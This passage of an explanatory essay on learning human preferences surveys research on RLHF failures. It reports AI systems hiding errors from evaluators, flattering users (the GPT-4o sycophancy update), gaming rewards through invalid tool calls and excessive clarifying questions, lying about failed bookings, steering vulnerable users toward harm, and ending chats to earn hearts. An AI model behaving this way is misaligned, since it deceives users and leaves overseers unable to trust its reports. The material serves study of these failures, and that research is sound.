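| Too few | 0.04 | Not tested |
| Too many | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | 0.00 | 2.06 |

If the person could choose the best option, mistakes about the other options made little difference on average. The results for "too few" and "too many" mirror each other exactly, because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one mistake into the other. The large average in the bottom right corner comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake.

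The disastrous errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one case, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't consider the other route, but it did consider several shorter ones with less lava. It therefore inferred that the person liked long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. If the robot had also considered the other route, the choice would have been at least some evidence that the person disliked lava.

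Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. This probably makes a complete reversal less likely, but it can also cause errors. In the peanuts example, the assistant went wrong by including a bag Alice never noticed. In another of the researchers' tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot lost 0.67 because of that one extra option. It may be safer to ask the person which options they considered, which the researchers propose as future work. If Alice does something the assistant thought impossible, though, the assistant can easily detect that its choice set is wrong and switch to cautious behaviour.

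### Faults the person can't see

A person who rates an assistant's work can judge only the part they see, but standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the person had seen everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. A failed installation leaves an error message in the log unless the assistant has added a short instruction that discards such messages. A log with no message could therefore mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

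Lang and colleagues model the person as noisily rational about what the person *believes* happened. Suppose a household robot is dusting Alice's top shelf, where she keeps her good glasses. When the shelf looks tidy, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot broke nothing and a 10% chance that it broke a glass and hid the pieces.

| What the robot did | Real value to Alice | Value she expects from what she sees |
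|---|---|---|
| Broke nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Broke a glass and left the pieces | −4 | −4 |
| Broke a glass and hid the pieces | −5 | −0.5 |

With β = 1, Alice will prefer the hidden breakage to the visible one in 97% of comparisons. The assistant will infer that hiding the pieces is 3.5 better, when it is actually 1 worse. She would prefer the visible breakage only if she suspected a hidden one more than 80% of the times she saw a tidy shelf.

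Too much suspicion causes a different error. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the person suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant will look better to them when it prints a long report, even though they don't want to read one. The researchers compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

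Lang and colleagues call the first error *deceptive inflation*, because the person overestimates the result, and the second *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up too much to avoid being underestimated. They prove that a best-looking policy must involve at least one of these errors if what the person sees depends only on the situation and no policy is both the best and the best-looking.

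An assistant that knows what Alice believes when she sees a tidy shelf can correct for that belief. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had led to a poor policy. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the model of a person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as a correct model would have left no ambiguity about those values. Sometimes it does leave ambiguity. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard error messages, so the person's comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases, not whether the person minds the difference.

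In practice, an assistant would have to know the beliefs of each person who gives feedback, and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the things they care about. Developers could also combine quick ratings based on partial information with a few thorough inspections. In Alice's case, that might mean occasionally counting the glasses.

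A person's uncertainty can even help the assistant infer their preferences, if the assistant knows about it. If Alice knows for certain whether it will rain, her decision to take an umbrella reveals little about how much she minds getting wet. If she takes one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, she must think that getting wet is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that, for choices between two options, preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that this can work even for people who don't decide optimally. But in the tidy shelf example, the assistant wrongly assumes that Alice is certain.

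### Features that only accompany what people like

An assistant can also be wrong about which part of an outcome people are responding to. If Alice's best cups of tea have all come in the blue cup, the assistant may conclude that she likes blue.

Tien, He and colleagues studied this error with three simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They gave each task a known reward function and used it to generate more than 50,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts. They trained a neural network to infer a reward function from these comparisons, then trained a robot on the inferred function. The table compares this robot with one trained on the known reward function.

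| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding task shows that a reward function can predict preferences almost perfectly and still be wrong. In nearly all the attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth was better than one 10 cm in front, and one at the mouth was better still. Both "closer to the mouth is better" and "further towards the back of the head is better" fit these examples, and the network learned something closer to the second. The robot then moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

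In the reaching task, fast movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speed, from the network's inputs made this failure less severe. That didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon, which the network needed.

Leaving out a measurement that matters can be just as harmful. In one version of the feeding task, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the network had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Random mistakes in the preferences also made the robots perform worse, although the networks could still predict new comparisons with up to 99.5% accuracy.

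These results are a reason not to judge an inferred reward function by how well it predicts choices like those it learned from. Tien and colleagues generated the preferences by computer, without mistakes in the main tests, so human error can't explain the failures. More data and a larger network didn't solve the itch task, but it helped to give the network a direct signal of whether the robot had scratched the itch. Penalising the robot for straying too far from the attempts in the training data made the results worse. The researchers recommend asking people which features matter and collecting new comparisons as the robot learns. Even a few attempts in the training data with the spoon behind the head would have provided evidence against "further back is better".

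### Clicks that people regret

Alice eats a whole bowl of crisps at a party. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, but she was hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a measure of what people want. The paper assumes a platform that cares only about its users' wellbeing, so any harm comes from its wrong model of how they behave, not from greed.

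The model divides a person into two parts. One is impulsive and wants the next video if it looks appealing. The other thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each video, the thoughtful part remains interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the impulsive part still keeps the person watching with probability p after each video. While the thoughtful part is interested, a video is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The averages for a visit are then:

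videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos Alice is glad to watch and the second covers the ones she watches because she can't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
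| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Even harder | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Alice watches ten videos in both the third and last rows, but the visit is worth nothing to her in one case and 10 in the other. The platform can't tell the two visits apart from how long she stays. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only how hard the videos are to stop watching, the longest visits are always the ones worth nothing to her. This also explains the familiar pattern in which Alice watches more and more as the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, until one day she deletes her account.

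Engagement sometimes does reflect what a person wants. If Alice finishes a bowl of salad, the host can safely refill it, and some videos are both more tempting and more valuable. The platform needs to know whether it is showing videos of this kind, and the researchers suggest that even a small amount of other data could help it find out. They also assume that the thoughtful part's preferences are the real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and viewing data could not confirm it.

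In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order.

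The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied for the newest tweets.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
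| How they felt about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, so engagement carries some information about what people want. But for political tweets, engagement was misleading. The algorithm chose angrier ones, which users said they wanted less. The comparison accounts for whom people chose to follow, so the algorithm's choices weren't angrier simply because users followed angry accounts.

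As an alternative, Milli and colleagues ranked the same twenty or so tweets by whether each user said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal, and users did not get more tweets from their own side.

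The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge on a working platform, although its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it covered only one point in time. It doesn't show that stated preferences can fully replace engagement, since people can also choose to hear only from those who agree with them.

### When small errors stay small

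Every model of human behaviour contains some errors, so it matters which ones an assistant can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for the three standard models by examining what the assistant would infer from a person's complete policy if that person's behaviour differed slightly from the model.

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that leave at least the best policies correct |
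|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | The wrong β | Any, if the best action in each situation is still the likeliest and no action is impossible |
| Maximum causal entropy | The wrong weight on unpredictability | Some others, with no simple description |

Suppose Alice likes green tea best, then black, then mint. She picks green half the time, but she picks mint more often than black because the mint is at the front of the cupboard. An assistant that assumes she is noisily rational will correctly infer that green is her favourite, but it will rank mint above black. It can also go wrong if β varies from one situation to another. If she chooses her tea carefully and her lunch carelessly, it will overestimate how much tea matters to her.

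None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for the discount factor, since researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* examines how large the error in the inferred reward function can be in the worst case. When actions vary continuously, such as how much water to pour, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real reward function is very different from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the record. If Alice once poured 212.4 ml of water, for example, the invented person is peculiarly drawn to 212.4 ml but not to 212.5 ml.

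Real people are unlikely to be like this. If behaviour changes smoothly enough with the reward function, the study proves a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the model and the person

Divergence is zero when the model predicts the person's behaviour perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse. The number c measures how clearly behaviour distinguishes one set of weights from similar ones. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible average error. The smoothness condition rules out, for example, someone who becomes less likely to take an action as a reward increases, and then more likely again. The study shows that such people can exist, using a small map where going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

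Errors also stayed small in the study's tests, which used simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and ten real people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The real pilots tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the human model more like these pilots and less like a near-perfect one, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the pad's position was the only thing to infer and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the pilots' own behaviour.

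These findings can both be true because they concern different guarantees. Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward function to have exactly the right best policies, or exactly the right ranking, whatever the person wants. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they did not analyse this. The sensitivity study bounds the average error and assumes that only one reward function would fit if the human model were correct. This assumption excludes the ambiguities from the previous section, which Skalse and Abate's results about the discount factor and the environment depend on. Skalse and Abate note that these results may not hold when few reward functions are possible, and in the landing test the possible reward functions differed only in the position of the pad.

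The previous section's disagreement about how to measure error matters here too. Suppose tea is worth 2.0 to Alice and coffee 1.9, and the assistant infers the reverse. The squared error is only 0.02, but the ranking is wrong. By Skalse and Abate's standard, the inference has failed, although Alice would lose only 0.1 in value each morning if the assistant served coffee.

Neither result would protect the assistant that watched Alice eat doughnuts. The lunch she is most likely to choose isn't the one she values most, so the noisily rational model can get her favourite wrong. The model predicts that someone who prefers the café by 1 will go there 73% of the time, but Alice goes only 33% of the time. The divergence between the prediction and her behaviour is 0.34, compared with 0.002 for someone who goes 70% of the time. The assistant could calculate Alice's divergence only if it already knew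 that she preferred the café. If it believes that she prefers doughnuts by 1, it predicts that she will eat them 73% of the time. She eats them 67% of the time, so the model seems to fit her very well.

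## What happens when an assistant is trained to produce good reactions?

So far, the assistant has used Alice's reactions only as evidence of what she wants. A developer can also use them as a reward and train the assistant to do more of whatever gets a thumbs-up. The assistant then influences the evidence that its developer judges it by.

Suppose half of the assistant's answers are good, and Alice gives a thumbs-up to 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An answer with a thumbs-up then has an 80% chance of being good. Training then teaches the assistant to open every answer with a compliment, and Alice starts to approve of 80% of the bad answers too. The share of answers with a thumbs-up rises from 50% to 80%, although no answer has improved. A thumbs-up is no longer evidence of quality, because an answer that gets one has the same 50% chance of being good as any other answer.

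An assistant trained to produce good reactions can learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measured signal without doing what the developer wanted the signal to measure. Noise in people's reactions matters more when an assistant is trained on them than when it only reads them, because training favours the answers that people rate too highly. The assistant can raise its score without helping the user by pleasing them, by avoiding the measurement, or by changing what they want.

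### Pleasing the person

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call the tendency to side with a person against the facts or good judgement *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
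- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Suppose honest criticism of Alice's essay scores 0.4 more than flattery on the main signal, while flattery scores 0.8 more on thumbs. Flattery then gets the higher total reward if the thumbs signal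 has more than half the weight of the main signal.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and user feedback were good. It has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block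 a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, but they may not. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about AI flattery, describes an experiment with 2,405 people by Stanford researchers, published in *Science*. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again, so a developer who rewarded trust or repeat visits might still reward flattery.

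The problem also occurs with feedback other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases when developers train models on human preferences, and shows how flaws in those preferences can lead a model to put agreement before accuracy.

### Avoiding the measurement

A model can also learn to avoid situations in which it might get a bad score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an example in March 2026. They work at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and train its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people using it. Each cycle takes about five hours:

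1. Collect billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
2. Convert their reactions into rewards.
3. Adjust the model to earn more reward.
4. Test the new version for obvious faults, then release it.

Because the cycle is short, people are nearly always reacting to the version being trained. Reactions to an older version would be a worse guide to what the current version should change.

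In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The researchers give no margins of error. They also don't list every signal in the reward, so the model may have been trained on the same measures they report. An edit that stays in the code is still harder to fake than a thumbs-up, because programmers have to keep working with the edited code.

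Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved *tool calls*, the fixed-format requests it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.4, so the model does better if the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by giving invalid calls a negative reward.

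The other exploit was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but Composer was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. The researchers saw in their monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

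Doing less isn't always a form of cheating. In an earlier project, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, trained a model that suggests code as people type. In a simplified version of their reward, the model earns 0.75 if the person accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the person accepts, then:

average reward for a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

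The model should therefore stay silent when p is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer to read. A neutral score for silence makes sense here because nobody asked for a suggestion, but a programmer who asks Composer for an edit and gets a broken tool call is worse off.

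### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real people are trying to get something done and will complain, which alerts developers to the exploit. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead for the next version of Composer supports part of this argument, saying that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production.

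But complaints can discourage cheating only if they affect the reward. Broken tool calls probably annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect training. Monitoring, rather than user complaints, revealed that the model was asking too many questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what people want, but both exploits arose because the reward failed to capture that.

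The argument also depends on people noticing the fault. Programmers often do, because bad code fails. Flattery is harder to notice, and the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses posts in which some people who noticed sycophancy stopped confiding in ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. One warned that lonely people come to accept it. If the people who object leave, their reactions disappear from the training data, much like Cursor's broken tool calls, and more of the reward comes from people who enjoy the flattery.

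The five-hour cycle helps Cursor fix an exploit soon after someone finds it, but it also delivers new exploits to users within hours. Jackson and colleagues expect later versions to work for hours without supervision. People will then react less often, but to a finished piece of work, which should make their reactions more reliable.

### Changing the person

Suppose Alice tells her assistant never to order cigarettes for her, whatever she says later. A month later, she tells it to ignore that and order a packet. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a similar example, about fast food, to raise the question of which request the assistant should follow. The question is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about smoking if that is easier than helping her quit.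 She could end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she was trying to quit.

In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories n times gives a total of:

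−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

The total is −100 for one round, 0 for two and +100 for three. An assistant that looks at least three rounds ahead and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement have this incentive.

Preferences that a person acquires later can be genuine too. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the ratings can stay the same, but most people would be glad that somebody made him practise. So an assistant can't tell from the ratings alone whether it has manipulated someone or taught them something. The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

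| Whose judgement counts | What follows |
|---|---|
| Alice at each moment | Changing her pays if she is easier to satisfy afterwards |
| Alice at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Alice at the start | The assistant may hold her to old wishes, even if she has good reasons to change |
| Alice as she would have become without the assistant | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
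| Alice at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how she changes | It may often have to do nothing |
| Alice right after each action | It ignores later effects, and some manipulation works at once |
| One version of Alice, picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick |
| Every version of Alice, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | It may often have to do nothing |

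Standard RLHF is closest to the second row. People judge an answer after reading it, so anything in it that wins them over counts in its favour.

Relying on Alice's original preferences doesn't necessarily prevent the assistant from changing her either. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that acts on this wish pushes him to write, and he turns into someone who hates being a poet. The assistant then keeps him writing because his earlier self would have wanted that.

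The table is also relevant to OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. No planning horizon is safe in every case. A longer horizon helps when people come to regret something. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but erodes trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives an assistant more time to change people and then benefit from their approval. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences, an assistant with a long enough horizon will always change the person if the new preferences allow a higher average reward.

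The paper still expresses cautious hope, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of whose wishes count. But a friend, unlike such an assistant, isn't usually trained on millions of people's reactions.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training an assistant to produce good reactions leads to manipulation. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they trained the model towards the conversations with the best reactions and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations. The simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour in four settings.

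| Setting | Why the user gives misleading feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants encouragement for something harmful | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Can't see that the booking failed | To say it succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Enjoys the result in the short term | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

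The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it could first arise only through random variation in the model's answers. It also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users open to manipulation. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and gave sensible feedback. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% didn't protect the vulnerable users, because the model earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

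Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who checks conversations with 50 random users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

In one of the two remedies they tried, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The model still scored better on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

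They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings, which customers would have discovered at the airport. Instead, it learned to steer people away from booking in ways they might never notice, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

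When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning also quite often showed that the model was willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, though it didn't say so in its messages to them. The reasoning rarely contained an openly harmful motive.

These results depend on how the simulated users behave. Williams and colleagues chose what kind of feedback the simulated users gave, and concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are also sensitive to wording. When the researchers told them to be less polite, 11 of 18 test tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The experiment by Williams and colleagues is therefore good evidence that training can teach an assistant to find and exploit vulnerable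 people if their feedback rewards it, but it doesn't show how many such people there are.

### Training on real people's reactions

In the closest test with real people, Meta trained a reward model to predict when someone would respond to its chatbot with a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts each version received.

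Han and colleagues then trained new versions of the assistant to get heart reactions as well as to be helpful and safe, and compared them on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and with the highest weight it also began to end conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had learned this and gave a high score to a reply that answered a greeting with a farewell. At the highest weight, the chatbot received 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages but said "bye" in about 2,000 more of them.

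Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because replies that closed the conversation were more likely to get a heart. Composer learned to ask too many, because it could avoid a bad score by asking. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most open to influence. The researchers broke down the results by type of conversation rather than by person, so they can't tell whether the chatbot treated a small vulnerable group differently.

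Han and colleagues avoided the repetitive goodbyes by using the lower weight, but lost most of the extra hearts. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, but didn't test this.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Meta, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group concluded that models that predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later, and they often give one at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained to get thumbs-ups therefore learns to be long-winded and flattering. The researchers now use predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers when choosing training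 examples, and rely mainly on trained annotators for the reward.

The researchers also limit how hard they optimise any reward model, because of what happened with version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When people tried version 12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Since then, the researchers have aimed for a win rate of about 60%, and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions.

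This is practical evidence that a very high predicted score can be a bad sign. But Nie and colleagues judge success by engagement, so their limit only keeps the reward model from drifting away from what holds people's attention. It would not have helped them detect a character that Alice couldn't stop talking to but later wished she hadn't met.

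## When should an assistant act on its estimate, and when should it ask?

Alice has asked the assistant to throw out the old newspapers. There are two piles by the front door, and the assistant thinks she means the taller one. Throwing out the pile she meant is worth 1 to her. Throwing out the other is worth −4, because it contains articles she has been saving. Asking costs 0.2, since she has to stop what she is doing, but it settles the matter. If p is the assistant's confidence in its guess, then:

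value of acting = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

value of asking = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Acting is better than asking only when p is above 96%. At 90%, acting is worth 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If Alice is on a plane and can't answer, the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the assistant should act when p is above 80%.

The same calculation works for other values:

act without asking if p > 1 − cost of asking ÷ (gain if right + loss if wrong)

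| Situation | Value of a wrong guess | Cost of asking | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The papers go straight to the dump | −4 | 0.2 | 96% |
| The papers stay in a box in the hall until morning | −0.5 | 0.2 | 87% |
| Alice's passport may be in one of the piles | −39 | 0.2 | 99.5% |
| Alice is in a meeting | −4 | 0.8 | 84% |

The box lowers the threshold because Alice can take the papers back out. An assistant can sometimes make an action reversible instead of asking. At 90% confidence, using the box is worth 0.85, compared with 0.8 for asking and 0.5 for going straight to the dump.

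The assistant can also wait instead of asking. In the kitchen, three steps towards the kettle made the assistant 95% confident, just short of the 96% threshold. A fourth step would raise its confidence to 98%.

The penalty for asking has to include the burden on Alice. If the penalty is zero, the threshold is 100% and the assistant should always ask, much as Cursor's Composer learned to do when questions carried no penalty. But one answer may settle many later cases. If Alice's answer also covers the next nine piles of newspapers, the penalty per pile is 0.02 and the threshold rises to 99.6%.

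Answers can also be wrong. If Alice misunderstands the question 3% of the time and the assistant does whatever she says, the threshold falls to 93%.

The rule is only as reliable as the assistant's estimate of its own confidence. The assistant that watched Alice eat doughnuts would be 98% sure after a dozen lunches that she preferred them to the café, and would buy them without asking. Many language-model agents don't calculate a confidence at all. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that these agents often make assumptions early in a conversation that lead to poor results, and proposes keeping a list of possible goals in plain words, each with a probability that changes as the person says more.

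### Assistance games

So far, Alice has only answered questions. In an *assistance game*, she and the assistant are two players on the same side, and each can adapt to the other. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- the possible situations, and how each player's actions change them
- the actions open to the person and to the assistant
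- one reward function that scores both players, part of which only the person knows
- the probabilities that both players initially give to the possible values of the unknown part

The assistant always aims to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. An assistant that instead adopted Alice's reward function as its own might learn from her evening routine that tea is good and make a cup for itself.

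The shared reward gives Alice a reason to act in ways that show what she wants, because she benefits when the assistant understands her. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In this example, the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51.

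| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

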